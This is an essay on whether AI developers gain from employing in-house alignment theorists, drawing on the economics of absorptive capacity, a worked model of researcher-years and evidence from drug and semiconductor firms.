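# Absorptive capacity as a reason for AI developers to keep in-house alignment theorists

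## What absorptive capacity is, and the question it raises about alignment theory

Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it. Wesley Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University and Daniel Levinthal of the University of Pennsylvania introduced the idea in two papers, published in 1989 and 1990. They argued that a company's own research both produces new results and keeps the company able to understand other people's. This gave economists a new explanation of why companies run laboratories whose findings their competitors can read for free.

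The idea is also relevant to how AI companies staff their safety work. Much of the theory about how to make AI systems do what people intend comes from researchers outside those companies, funded by public and philanthropic money. The companies that train the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (developers, for short), can read this work for free. But if Cohen and Levinthal's argument applies to them, understanding it well may require employees who do similar work. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI developers, so the case for it rests on analogy with other industries and on a few episodes in AI.

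### Why a company would pay for results that its rivals can use

The puzzle is older than the term. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated knowledge as a commodity with unusual properties. It can cost a great deal to produce but often costs very little to pass on. Any buyer can reproduce it, so a single sale can end the seller's monopoly. A buyer also cannot tell what it is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay for it. Patents help only in part, because using knowledge tends to reveal it and because employees take it with them when they change jobs. Economists use the word spillover for knowledge that others can use without paying its producer.

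Arrow expected private enterprise to underinvest in research of all kinds, and most of all in basic research. Research is risky, the firm that does it captures only part of the value, and one piece of knowledge can serve a thousand users as easily as one. He took basic research to be work whose output serves only as an input to further research, and he thought it likely to have commercial value for a firm only if the firm could keep others from using it. He proposed that governments, or other bodies that do not answer to profit and loss, fund research.

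Richard Nelson had set out a similar view in a 1959 paper on the economics of basic science. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, recalled that he and Arrow both saw the matter largely in terms of "market failure". His 1959 paper had also favoured universities and public laboratories over business ones, because they were more used to making their findings fully public. He later came to think that explaining university science as a remedy for market failure gives a distorted picture, because it leaves out how scientific communities work.

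Yet some firms did spend heavily on research. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, employed 15,000 people at its peak in the late 1960s, about 1,200 of them with PhDs, according to *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018). In 1959, Nelson attributed such spending to diversification, because a firm with many product lines can use an unpredictable discovery in more places and so capture more of its value.

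Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, looked instead at what a firm needs to know before it can innovate. They suggested that firms may do basic research less for particular results than for the background knowledge that lets them exploit other people's results quickly. A firm might use that knowledge to develop its own innovations, or to become a "fast second" when a competitor makes a major advance. On this view, a laboratory can be worth funding even if most of its findings become known outside the firm.

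Cohen and Levinthal suggested that absorptive capacity may explain why some firms invest in basic research, but they did not show that it is the main motive of firms in general. Their statistical tests covered American manufacturers' R&D spending as a whole, and they drew the point about basic research afterwards as an implication. They also argued that a firm's own research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity when outside knowledge takes no specialised expertise to use. Much of the disagreement about in-house alignment theorists is about how much specialised expertise it takes to use outside work on alignment theory.

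In the same year, Rosenberg's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (1990) gave an answer that overlaps with theirs. According to AcaWiki's summary, Rosenberg argued that taking part in a research community may be the best way for firms to keep in touch with it. He also gave other reasons. Firms that plan far ahead can treat basic research as a slow investment. Some basic discoveries, including ones that won Nobel Prizes, came by accident from applied work. And basic research can signal competence where a government is the dominant buyer. So employing theorists would not show that a developer wants to absorb outside work. It might be hoping for results of its own, or wanting to show governments that it takes safety seriously.

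Corporate research was already in decline when Rosenberg asked his question, as Arora and colleagues point out. Basic and applied research together made up 28% of US corporate R&D in 1985 and less than 20% in 2015, with development accounting for the rest. Meanwhile, corporate patents came to cite the companies' own papers less and outside papers more. This seems to count against absorptive capacity, since firms relied more on outside science while devoting a smaller share of their R&D to research. Arora and colleagues suggest this happened partly because universities and start-ups had begun to package research in ways that made it easier for large firms to absorb. If so, how much research a firm needs to do itself depends partly on how much outsiders do to make their work usable, and whoever funds the outsiders can influence that.

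Firms may still do too little research even when they have a private reason to do it. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (2015), Aghion and Jaravel noted that a gap remains between what competing firms spend and what would be best for society, even after accounting for absorptive capacity. The gap could be wide for alignment theory. Cohen and Levinthal had in mind knowledge that a firm applies "to commercial ends", but much of the benefit of a safer AI system goes to people who are neither the developer's shareholders nor its customers.

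### Getting outside knowledge into an organisation

Cohen and Levinthal's definition has three steps: recognition, assimilation and application. Recognition means seeing that a piece of work matters, perhaps before it has any known use. Assimilation means understanding the work well enough to build on it. For a theorem about AI systems, that would include knowing which assumptions the result most depends on and whether they hold for the systems the developer trains. Application means changing something the organisation does, such as a training method or a safety test. An organisation can fail at any of these steps. For example, everyone on a team might understand and admire a paper but change nothing about how they work.

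Absorptive capacity depends on what people already know, and Cohen and Levinthal drew on psychology to explain why. In one study they cite, students who already knew Pascal learned LISP, another programming language, much more effectively than students who were new to programming, partly because they understood the concepts better. People need a good deal of practice on related problems, not just a brief exposure to the background material, before the skill transfers.

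Cohen and Levinthal also argued that the ability to absorb existing knowledge and the ability to create new knowledge develop so similarly that there is little reason to distinguish them. Applied to alignment theory, this suggests that the best judge of a new proof is someone who has tried to prove similar things. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from studies of individual learners and may not apply to companies.

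A gatekeeper is an employee who follows outside research and translates it for colleagues, a role that matters most when those colleagues would struggle with the original. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a few gatekeepers would always be enough. Colleagues must know enough to follow the translation, and if their expertise is very different from the gatekeeper's, they may need to know a lot. In fast-moving and unpredictable fields, nobody can say in advance which team could use a given result, so it is better to expose many people to outside work than to route everything through one person.

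Suppose a developer with thousands of engineers employs a single complexity theorist. She reads a proof about how to check the work of a system more capable than its supervisor, and she explains it to the people who train models. They have no use for it. Another team two floors away is stuck on the problem the proof addresses, but she has never met them.

Team members who share a specialised vocabulary talk to one another easily, but they can lose the ability to take in ideas phrased differently. At the extreme, they resist ideas from outside, which is known as the "not-invented-here" syndrome. Cohen and Levinthal thought this might explain why project groups studied by Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had worked together.

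The most serious failure is lockout, in which an organisation that stops investing in a quickly moving field may never again be able to use new knowledge from it, however valuable that knowledge becomes. This happens partly because an organisation without expertise misses the signs that the field has become promising, so it never revises its low opinion of the field. Knowledge also builds on earlier knowledge, and catching up late costs more than keeping up would have. An organisation that does notice what it is missing may therefore sensibly decide that catching up is no longer worth the money. Cohen and Levinthal suspected that some apparent cases of not-invented-here are really lockout, in which the idea was too far from anything the staff knew.

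They also noticed that, ironically, a firm already needs some absorptive capacity to see what absorptive capacity is worth. This resembles the problem Arrow found with buying information, except that it affects the ability to judge a whole field.

Cohen and Levinthal judged hiring, consultants and acquisitions "somewhat limited" as substitutes when new expertise has to mesh with a firm's other activities, which is a reason against waiting to hire experts until a theory has proved useful. Much of what an effective expert needs to know is particular to the firm, such as its problems, its routines and who can help with what. Often nobody has written this down, and people learn it only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cited research showing that new technical staff take considerable time to integrate. They also quoted a defence of keeping Bell Labs inside AT&T, on the grounds that its researchers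 had to understand both the state of the art and the telephone system's problems.

This argument is about delay, which matters more when alignment theory and AI are advancing quickly. A developer loses little by hiring theorists late and letting them settle in if the theory will take ten years to mature. But if the theory suddenly becomes useful while the developer is training a more capable system every few months, even a short wait could do serious harm.

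Cohen and Levinthal thought that a firm picks up absorptive capacity as a by-product of its ordinary work when the outside knowledge is close to what it already does. When the knowledge is unrelated to that work, the firm has to build the capacity on purpose, and doing so "may not even occur to the firm". Alignment theory could well be this more distant kind of knowledge.

### Alignment theory, and three questions that are easy to confuse

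Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on making AI systems do what people intend. Its central results are definitions, proofs or arguments rather than experimental findings about models. In work on AI debate, for instance, researchers use complexity theory to study what a weak judge can learn from two strong AI systems arguing against each other. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, works on mechanistic estimation, which means estimating a neural network's average behaviour from its internal structure instead of from a large sample of its outputs.

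Alignment theory is basic research aimed at a practical problem, which is not unusual. Nelson admitted that in 1959 he still half believed that basic scientists work with little thought of applications, and that studying the history of the transistor changed his mind. He cites two surveys in which industrial research managers named the academic fields that had contributed most to their success. These were mostly fields that pursue deep understanding to solve practical problems. That is mildly encouraging for alignment theory, but a practical aim does not make a result easy to use, and a theorist may be working on a problem that developers expect to meet only in later systems.

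Many of the people who work on alignment at developers are experimentalists, who train models, measure how the models behave and adjust the training. In a 2025 review of technical AI safety, Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalents worked on what it calls iterative alignment, which means nudging models by optimising their output. Most were in the teams that refine models after their initial training. The estimate is rough, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. Even so, a developer's count of alignment researchers is not a count of its theorists. Here, an in-house theorist is an employee who produces alignment theory or has the training to judge it at research level. Experimentalists' daily work probably lets them absorb other people's experiments with little extra effort, but it may not help them at all with a proof.

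So there are three questions. Must a developer produce alignment theory? Must it employ people who can read it at research level, whether or not they write any? Or is it enough that its experimentalists can use the results? It is easy to argue for one answer and claim to have established another, and the policies that follow have very different costs.

The data in Cohen and Levinthal's paper cannot separate producing research from reading it, because R&D spending covers both. Cohen and Levinthal allow that firms can also build absorptive capacity in other ways, such as sending staff for advanced technical training. In his MIT doctoral thesis, Lim (2000) examined several mechanisms, including a firm's R&D, its investment in basic research, its connections with outside scientists and a science-oriented research environment. He found that absorptive capacity varies by industry, scientific area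 and the stage a technology has reached. A developer could bring in outside theorists as visitors and give its staff time to study their work without publishing any theorems.

Showing that a developer must produce theory would require comparing people with the same training. Suppose two developers each employ ten complexity theorists, but only one lets them keep proving theorems. If that developer picks up outside results sooner, or catches errors the other misses, then producing theory helps in itself. If the two do equally well, absorptive capacity gives no reason to pay for original theory, although there may be other reasons. One could also track individual theorists over time to see whether those who stop doing research have more trouble understanding the literature.

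Testing the case for employing theorists to read outside research would require comparing developers that have them with developers that don't. Even a clear difference might not be due to the theorists, because a developer that hires them probably cares more about theory to begin with. It would be more informative to trace the history of particular results, including who first noticed the work, who explained it to whom, and whether it would have reached the developer without that person.

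If experimentalists are enough, outside theory should sometimes have changed a developer's methods without a theorist's help. Such cases would probably occur where outsiders had already turned a theorem into an algorithm, with working code and a test showing that it helps. Cohen and Levinthal call knowledge that fits a firm's particular needs "targeted," and they expected firms to need less research of their own to absorb it. Many such cases would be a reason to pay outsiders to do more of this translation and to worry less about who is on the developer's staff.

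When a developer acquires a theory by hiring its author, this is little evidence of whether the existing staff could have learned it from the paper. Neglect of a theory is even harder to interpret. A developer may ignore a theory because nobody there can see its value, as expected under lockout, or because competent people looked and found that it had none yet. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases until the theory is shown to be useful elsewhere. If other organisations then adopt it and the developer still ignores it, lockout becomes the better explanation.

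## Cohen and Levinthal's model and the manufacturing data

How much a developer gains from having its own theorists depends on how much theory it already does and on how hard the outside work is to learn. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, put both into one equation. A firm's usable knowledge, z, is what it finds out for itself plus what it absorbs from others:

z = M + γ(θR + T)

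M is the firm's own research, R is its rivals' research, and θ is the share of R that leaks out. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as from universities and government laboratories. γ is absorptive capacity, the fraction of the leaked research and T that the firm can use. It rises with M and falls with β, the difficulty of learning.

A firm's own R&D, M, adds to its knowledge directly and also raises γ, the fraction of available outside knowledge it can absorb. Earlier economists had in effect set γ to one, assuming that firms could absorb all of it. For an AI developer, theory from universities and nonprofits is part of T, the knowledge that comes from outside the industry. Theory published by other developers is part of R, their research, and belongs to the portion that spills over.

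A harder field (a higher β) lowers γ at any given level of research, but Cohen and Levinthal assumed that it also makes each extra bit of research raise γ by more. This is why they expected firms that face difficult outside knowledge to spend more on R&D.

### Why leaks can lead firms to do more research

If patents weaken, more of every firm's research leaks out, which discourages research, as Arrow and Nelson described. But each firm also has more outside findings to draw on. It can use them only as far as its own research allows, so its own research becomes worth more. Cohen and Levinthal showed that when learning is difficult, the gain from learning can outweigh the loss to imitators. The difficulty of learning also protects the firm, because rivals struggle to use whatever leaks from its laboratory.

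The balance depends on how much a rival's advance hurts the firm. If two companies sell nearly the same product to the same customers, a leaked finding can cost its owner a large share of sales, and the chance to learn from the rival may not make up for that. A rival's advance does less damage in an industry with many competitors. It also does less damage where buyers respond strongly to lower prices, because cheaper production then enlarges the market.

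Frontier AI developers are few and compete closely, so leaks of most of their research probably hurt them a lot. Leaks of alignment theory may hurt less, because a developer that gets better at checking its models' behaviour probably takes few customers from the others, and they benefit if it avoids an accident that would damage the whole industry. This is a guess about the market, and a developer that sells its products as the safest might disagree.

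Later theorists have questioned whether leaks raise research spending, even in Cohen and Levinthal's own setting. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, pointed out that their formal results covered only firms' first-order responses and that they used numerical simulations for the rest. He solved a two-firm version in full. In his model, a firm's ability to learn from its rival can discourage the rival from doing research, which leaves less to learn. The need to absorb a rival's research increased research spending only when the market was small or the learning effect was weak. Bae (2016), in *R&D Spillovers with Endogenous Absorptive Capacity*, found that total research falls as spillovers grow, because firms put more into exploiting each other's work but cut their original research by more.

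Ceccagnoli (2005), in *Firm Heterogeneity, Imitation, and the Incentives for Cost Reducing R&D Effort*, reported no empirical consensus on whether spillovers reduce the incentive to do research. That dispute is about learning from rivals, but much alignment theory comes from people who don't compete with AI developers. For their work, the link in the model between M, a firm's own R&D, and T, knowledge from outside its industry, is more relevant.

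### A worked example

We can see what that link implies for staffing with a simplified model that leaves out rivals and counts all research in researcher-years. Suppose outsiders have produced T = 60 researcher-years of alignment theory, and a developer that has done M researcher-years of its own can use a fraction γ = M/(M + β) of that work. Here β is the amount of its own research the developer needs before it can use half of the outside work. If M = 5 and β = 20, the developer can use 5/25 of the 60 researcher-years, which is 12, and its own 5 bring the total to 17.

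| Own research (M) | Easy field (β = 2) | Hard field (β = 20) | Very hard field (β = 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 21 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 47.9 | 17 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 74.5 | 50 | 25.5 |

These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody appears to have measured β for alignment theory, and absorption may not follow this curve.

The zeros in the first row are also an assumption. Grünfeld's more general learning function lets a firm use some share of outside research for free, and it reduces to this one when that share is zero. If the share were a fifth, a developer with no theorists would get 12 of the 60 researcher-years. In the hard field, a developer with M = 20 would have 56, so its own research would add 44 instead of 50. Bae objected that free absorption contradicts the idea of absorptive capacity. That may be right by definition, but an experimentalist can surely get something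 from a theory paper that contains a clear algorithm.

The example also contradicts Cohen and Levinthal's assumption that a higher β, meaning a harder field, always makes additional in-house research more valuable. Going from 5 to 20 researcher-years lets the developer absorb 11.7 more researcher-years of outside theory in the easy field and 18 more in the hard field, as they would expect, but only 4 more in the very hard field. In general, a small increase in M is worth 1 + βT/(M + β)² per researcher-year, and raising β increases this value only when M is larger than β.

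Leahy and Neary's *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (2007) criticised the assumption on similar grounds. In its more general model, difficulty runs from zero, where a firm absorbs everything, to one, where it absorbs nothing. At either extreme, a firm's own research cannot affect how much it absorbs. So as a field gets harder, a firm's own research must first become more useful for absorption and later become less useful.

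This weakens the argument that developers need more in-house theorists because alignment theory is hard. A developer that has almost none gains less from adding one when the field is hard. The first researcher-year yields 21 in the easy field and 3.9 in the hard one. An advocate would have to show that the theory is hard enough to need specialists but not so hard that a team of realistic size gets little from it.

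The value of hiring a single theorist also depends on the shape of the learning curve. In this example the first researcher-year always adds the most, so one theorist seems well worth hiring. But Grünfeld thought an S-shaped curve might be more realistic. On such a curve the first few researchers achieve little, and absorption rises quickly only once there are enough of them. A developer might then gain almost nothing from one theorist but enough from a team of eight to justify their salaries. Aghion and Jaravel made a related point about countries that lag behind in technology. When absorptive capacity is low enough, more outside knowledge may not increase the private incentive to build that capacity. If developers are in that position, funding more outside theory will not by itself lead them to hire people who can read it.

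Leahy and Neary found another weakness in Cohen and Levinthal's equation, which is that γ does not depend on how much outside research there is. A developer with M = 20 in the hard field can use half of the outside theory whether outsiders have produced 60 researcher-years of it or 6,000. In practice, a small team would fall behind as the literature grew.

The equation also assumes that the same work produces new results and keeps the firm able to understand other people's. Savin and Egbetokun (2013), in *Emergence of Innovation Networks from R&D Cooperation with Endogenous Absorptive Capacity*, also added own and absorbed knowledge together, but made firms divide their research budget between producing new results and building the capacity to absorb outside ones. Suppose a developer in the hard field has 20 researcher-years and spends half on proving theorems and half on studying outside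 work. It then has 10 of its own plus a third of the 60 from outside, or 30 in all, compared with 50 if all its research served both purposes. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how well proving theorems keeps people able to judge other people's.

For a developer with M = 5, lowering β from 20 to 2 raises usable knowledge from 17 to 47.9, almost as much as quadrupling its own research would with β still at 20. Clearer writing or working code might lower β, which matters to an outside funder deciding whether to pay for people inside or outside developers.

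### What manufacturers spent

Cohen and Levinthal tested their model on American manufacturing. They used Federal Trade Commission data on R&D spending and sales from 1975 to 1977, covering 1,719 business units of 318 firms in 151 lines of business. They combined this data with a survey of R&D managers, who rated on a seven-point scale how relevant eleven fields of science were to technical progress in their line of business. The managers also rated the importance of outside sources of knowledge, such as universities and suppliers.

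Nobody had measured how hard this knowledge was to learn, so Cohen and Levinthal used the type of science as a proxy. They reasoned that firms need to do more of their own research to use basic science than applied science, because basic science is less targeted at their needs. They treated a field's relevance as a measure of how much useful knowledge it offered. If absorptive capacity matters, firms should spend more on R&D in response to relevant basic science than to equally relevant applied science.

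As Cohen and Levinthal's model predicted, R&D spending was more positively associated with ratings for basic science than with ratings for applied science. In one of their three estimation methods, a one-point higher rating for a basic field went with extra R&D spending of about 0.19% of sales (a coefficient of 0.189). A one-point higher rating for an applied field went with spending that was lower by about 0.08% of sales (a coefficient of -0.080). The difference between the coefficients was significant at the 1% level under all three methods.

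Computer science did not fit the pattern. Cohen and Levinthal had classed it as applied, but its coefficient was similar to those of some basic sciences. They suggested this was because the field had advanced quickly, which would force firms to do more research to keep up. The explanation is plausible and follows from their theory, but they offered it after seeing the result. Computer science is also the field in their data closest to alignment theory, some of which draws on theoretical computer science.

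Among the outside sources, universities had the largest coefficient, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers. Cohen and Levinthal expected this order, which runs from the least to the most targeted source. Government laboratories differed significantly from materials suppliers under two of the methods, and materials suppliers differed significantly from equipment suppliers under the third. Cohen and Levinthal reported no significant difference between universities and government laboratories.

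Cohen and Levinthal gauged spillovers between rivals by how well firms could protect their innovations, for instance through patents, secrecy or a head start, since better protection means fewer spillovers. Protection raised R&D spending more in industries that relied mainly on applied science, where learning was easier. This suggests that spillovers did less harm to the incentive to invest in R&D where learning was harder. Protection also raised spending more in concentrated industries, where a rival's advance is likely to hurt a firm more.

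Cohen and Levinthal then checked whether spillovers could raise R&D spending overall. Four industry groups had enough data: food processing, chemicals, machinery and electrical equipment. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on R&D where spillovers were greater. The method that included units with no R&D gave estimates in the same direction, but they narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. Cohen and Levinthal did not consider this a direct test of the model.

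### What the spending data leave open

All these results are about spending, and the data do not record whether doing its own research helped any firm understand outside research sooner or use it better. Firms might also spend more in industries that rely on basic science because research is more profitable there. Cohen and Levinthal discuss this possibility as a separate kind of technological opportunity, in which each new piece of knowledge improves products by more, as in semiconductors compared with steel. They left it out of the 1990 version of the model because it led to the same predictions. Those shared predictions make it harder to tell whether the regressions picked up this effect or absorptive capacity.

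The survey ratings were also averages for whole industries. They can help explain why chemical firms spend more than food companies, but not why one chemical firm uses university research better than another, which is closer to what an AI developer would want to know. The sample is large, but it covers manufacturers in the 1970s, most of which were trying to make better or cheaper goods.

Later work comes closer to measuring learning itself. Leahy and Neary cite support from a panel of industries in thirteen OECD countries, data on individual firms, and a case study of drug companies. They were most persuaded by Wakelin's 1998 study of exporters, which used one dataset to sort firms into innovators and non-innovators and another to measure spillovers. The innovators' exports were more sensitive to R&D spillovers. This is better evidence than spending alone, but innovators may differ from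 non-innovators in many other ways.

*The network advantage* (2026) applies the idea of absorptive capacity to AI patenting and the use of university research from other regions. It reports that privately owned firms turn such research into local innovation more consistently than foreign-owned firms do, and links this to their greater absorptive capacity. But a firm can patent an AI application without knowing any alignment theory.

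The most direct challenge came from Knott (2008), in *R&D/Returns Causality*. Studies of R&D productivity usually find that a firm gains more from its rivals' research when it does more research itself. Knott found this puzzling because a firm that does half of its industry's R&D should have little to learn from competitors that each do 5% and are probably just catching up. She proposed that some firms are better at research than others, and that they spend more because they get more from each dollar. Their spending would then be a result of their ability, not its cause.

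Knott tested this by letting firms differ in how much their output responded to their own R&D and to their rivals'. The absorptive capacity effect was then no longer significant. Firms that were better at research invested more in it, but their investment had no effect on how much they benefited from spillovers. In Newswise's *Measurements of a Firm's IQ Linked to Its Profitability*, Knott added that firms that are poor at their own R&D seem better at using rivals' innovations. According to WashU's *The Origins of Organizational IQ*, she took up the question partly because of evidence that many firms spend little on research and still gain a lot from other companies' knowledge.

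If Knott is right, comparisons between AI developers could mislead in the same way. The developer with the most theorists might make the best use of outside theory only because it is a well-run research organisation. In that case, a badly run developer that hired ten theorists would gain much less than the comparison suggests.

Knott's result can be partly reconciled with Cohen and Levinthal's model. She studied what firms learn from rivals, who work on similar products and whose innovations a firm can often copy by taking them apart. Such knowledge is highly targeted to the firm's needs, so β may be low and the firm's own research may add little to what it absorbs. A theorem from a university department is less targeted, so the firm's own research may help more. Knott's finding therefore may not apply to alignment theory, but this is not evidence that in-house theorists help.

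A better test would measure learning directly. Researchers could give teams at several developers the same outside theory papers, some with a subtle flaw in the proof, and record who finds the flaw and who can tell whether the result applies to their developer's models. If teams with theorists did no better than equally able teams without them, the case for in-house theorists would look weak. Assigning theorists to some teams at random would make the test more informative and deal with Knott's objection.

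### How hard alignment theory is to learn

Without such a test, the best guide to β is Cohen and Levinthal's account of what makes knowledge hard to absorb. They list its complexity, how well it targets the firm's needs, how far new findings build on old ones, how fast the field moves and how much of it people have written down. Leahy and Neary add that difficulty also depends on the firm's own capabilities and on whether its research goes in a similar direction. So β will differ between developers and, for a single developer, between papers.

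Outside theory is often poorly targeted. A theorist may prove something about an idealised system with unlimited computing power, and someone has to work out whether the proof is relevant to a model that a developer will train next spring. An outsider may not know enough about the developer's training methods to do this, and the developer may not want to reveal them. But alignment theorists, unlike most university mathematicians, usually do have AI developers in mind as eventual users.

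Newer results also build on older ones. To follow a new protocol for AI debate, a reader needs to know the earlier protocols and some complexity theory. This raises β for a typical experimentalist, but much less for someone with a doctorate in complexity theory, who already has most of the background and only needs to catch up on a fairly young literature.

Alignment theory can be hard to absorb even when a written proof sets out every step, because a good deal of what theorists know does not get into the paper, such as which other definitions they tried, why those failed and which assumption they privately worry about. A reader can check the proof without this knowledge, but someone adapting the theorem to a real system probably needs it, and may need to talk to the author or have worked on similar problems.

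Speed is harder to judge. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a fast-moving field produces more to read and so takes more people to follow. Alignment theory has far fewer contributors than machine learning, so a handful of people might be able to keep up with the parts that matter to one developer. But AI systems change quickly, and a theorem that did not apply to last year's models may apply to this year's, so someone at the developer has to remember the theorem and notice when it becomes relevant.

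For a theorem about idealised systems, β is probably high when the readers are experimentalists and much lower when they are trained theorists. It should be lower still if the outsiders supply an algorithm with working code. Cohen and Levinthal expected an innovation to spread faster when it comes fully built into equipment, because users then need less expertise. Code can similarly reduce the expertise needed to use a theorem, but a team that runs the code without understanding the proof may not notice when the proof's assumptions stop holding.

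## Drug companies that kept scientists and companies that cut them

Drug companies are a better test than 1970s manufacturing of whether a firm's own research helps it use other people's. They draw heavily on university biology, patent most of their inventions and often let their scientists publish. Economists can therefore look for links between a company's patents and outside papers, whereas Cohen and Levinthal had only spending data.

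Drug companies did not always need much outside science to find a drug. *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Cockburn and Henderson, 2001) describes how companies in the 1950s and 1960s tried thousands of compounds on animals or in test tubes and kept whatever seemed to work, usually without knowing why. In the 1970s, publicly funded biologists began to explain the mechanisms behind many diseases. In 1972, for example, Laragh and his collaborators clarified one of the systems that regulate blood pressure. By 1975, several companies had used this work to design new tests for drugs, so their pharmacologists could look for a compound that blocked a particular enzyme instead of anything that lowered blood pressure in rats.

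Those companies recognised the work, understood it and changed their methods within about three years. Others were much slower, and economists have tried to find out what the quicker ones did differently.

### Publishing with outside scientists

The quicker companies may have known the right people. Cockburn and Henderson (1998), in *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, used data on ten major drug companies and measured this "connectedness" by how often a company's scientists wrote papers with publicly funded researchers. Their earlier version of the same work, *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research* (1997), measured performance as important patents per research dollar.

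The better-connected companies performed better. In their 2001 summary, Cockburn and Henderson wrote that research productivity varied by up to 30% with how well companies tapped outside knowledge.

Joint authorship is a reasonable measure of absorption. Co-authors spend months discussing their paper, and the company's scientist hears about failed experiments and unpublished results that journal readers don't. But some joint papers may have little to do with absorbing basic science, since many drug company papers report clinical trials.

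Cockburn and Henderson hesitated to put much weight on the estimate because they were unsure what caused the association. The connected companies also employed more star scientists and were more likely to promote people for their standing among outside researchers. They probably differed in other ways that are hard to observe, such as the quality of their staff. Cockburn and Henderson suggested that using public science takes a set of investments that together change how a company does research. If so, a developer that hired two theorists and encouraged them to write papers with academics might get very little of the 30%.

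Promoting scientists based on their standing among outside researchers may matter for AI developers too. Cockburn and Henderson thought it probably helped managers who could no longer judge their scientists' increasingly complex work. A research director whose own work is training models would have the same trouble judging a complexity theorist, and could ask other complexity theorists how good she is. But the theorist may then choose problems that impress her peers over problems the developer has.

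Burroughs Wellcome used outside expertise in a different way to develop AZT, the first drug that American regulators approved for treating HIV. A publicly funded researcher first made the compound in the early 1960s while looking for cancer drugs, and it sat for years in the company's compound library. The company learned of its potential against HIV only after sending it, with a dozen other candidates, to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, which had developed a test for such drugs. Burroughs Wellcome then led the clinical trials.

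An AI developer could similarly give outside theorists access to a model and let them try their methods on it. The developer would need less in-house theory than if it adapted the methods itself, but someone there would still have to decide which models to share and what to do about the results.

### Two routes from basic research to patents

Cockburn and Henderson compared companies with one another, so any lasting difference in management could explain their result. Leten, Kelchtermans and Belderbos (2022), in *How Does Basic Research Improve Innovation Performance*, dealt with part of this problem by following each company from 1995 to 2015. Their sample was the 50 drug companies with the highest R&D spending. They measured basic research by counting a company's papers in basic research journals, which excluded most clinical work. They measured innovation by counting its patents, giving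 more weight to those that later patents cited often. They also controlled for R&D spending.

When a company had published 10% more basic research over the previous four years, its innovation was about 2.3% higher. Leten and colleagues then used the scientific papers cited in patents to work out how much of this difference came through absorption.

A company with 10% more basic research had about 3.1% more citations to outside basic research in its patents, and each 1% increase in those citations went with 0.21% more innovation. Multiplying the two gives 0.65%, the part of the 2.3% that ran through outside science. The same calculation for citations to the company's own papers gives 0.11%, and that estimate was just short of significance at the 5% level.

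So absorption accounts for a little over a quarter of the association, about six times as much as the company's direct use of its own findings. The remaining two-thirds is explained by neither. Leten and colleagues suggest that basic research may also help a company recruit good scientists and find university partners. Some of the unexplained part could also be absorption that leaves no citation. For example, a scientist might read that a line of research is hopeless and persuade her colleagues to drop it, which would save the company a great deal of money without producing a patent that cites what she read.

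Patent citations are also a rough guide because patent examiners add some of them and inventors don't know all the papers cited. In two surveys that Leten and colleagues mention, inventors knew of 62% and 84% of the papers their patents cited. Leten and colleagues also counted papers that company scientists wrote with academics as the company's own research, so their results cannot show whether a company needs people who do basic research independently or only people who can collaborate on it.

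They separately measured formal R&D partnerships, relative to R&D spending, and found no significant link with innovation. This is weak evidence that signing agreements with outside groups may not help a company much.

Over the two decades, these companies cut their own basic research while citing far more of other people's. Among companies that Leten and colleagues could observe every year, the average number of basic papers over four years fell from 277 to 150, while citations to outside basic research rose from 200 to 3,107. Patents came to cite many more papers of every kind, so the rise in citations is not a reliable measure of how much more science the companies absorbed, but it does show that they continued to draw on outside work despite the cuts.

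The association between basic research and innovation was somewhat weaker after 2005, but citations accounted for about 60% of it, up from about 25%. The company's own papers made up 36% of the part that citations explained, up from 13%. Leten and colleagues think companies had become more selective and were funding research they could use in their own products. Alternatively, longer reference lists in patents may have made more of the existing links visible.

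### How chipmakers got by with less basic research

Drug companies may be unusual in how much they gain from doing basic research. Lim found that basic research in the drug industry was about as concentrated as innovation. In semiconductors, a few companies did most of the basic research, while innovation was spread much more widely. Since chipmakers learn a lot from one another, he concluded that many used others' findings without doing much basic research themselves.

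Lim studied in detail how the use of copper wiring in chips spread. Most of the knowledge came from IBM, and other companies' earlier R&D did not fully explain how they absorbed it. Their connections to universities, other companies and research consortia also mattered. A company with these connections did not need a scientific atmosphere of its own.

Lim also found that a company's own R&D helps it absorb knowledge from a scientific discipline, while outside connections are more useful for knowledge about a particular technology. A proof in complexity theory belongs to a discipline, so on this account a developer would need people who do related research to absorb it. If someone turns the proof into a procedure for checking a certain kind of model, the developer might learn the procedure well enough by working with the group that built it.

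Basic research also affected individual researchers differently in the two industries. Lim compared people who had published the same number of papers. Those who published more of them in basic journals were less likely to hold patents at IBM, AT&T and Intel, but held more patents at Merck and DuPont. Basic research seems to have taken researchers away from practical work at the first three companies and contributed to it at the other two. A theorist at an AI developer could be in either position, depending on whether her research helps with the problems her colleagues bring her.

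Leten and colleagues note that a later article by Lim found that in-house basic research had no effect on drug companies' patents and a negative effect on chipmakers' patents. Lim could not control for R&D spending, which may explain why the two studies disagree about drug companies.

### Why companies cut their research

If companies kept scientists mainly to absorb outside research, they should have wanted more scientists as that research grew. Publications by American university researchers rose by about 75% between 1981 and 2016. Yet Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found that research shrank as a share of corporate R&D over much of that period. In *Back to Basics* (2017), Arora, Belenzon and Sheer asked why companies invest in research at all.

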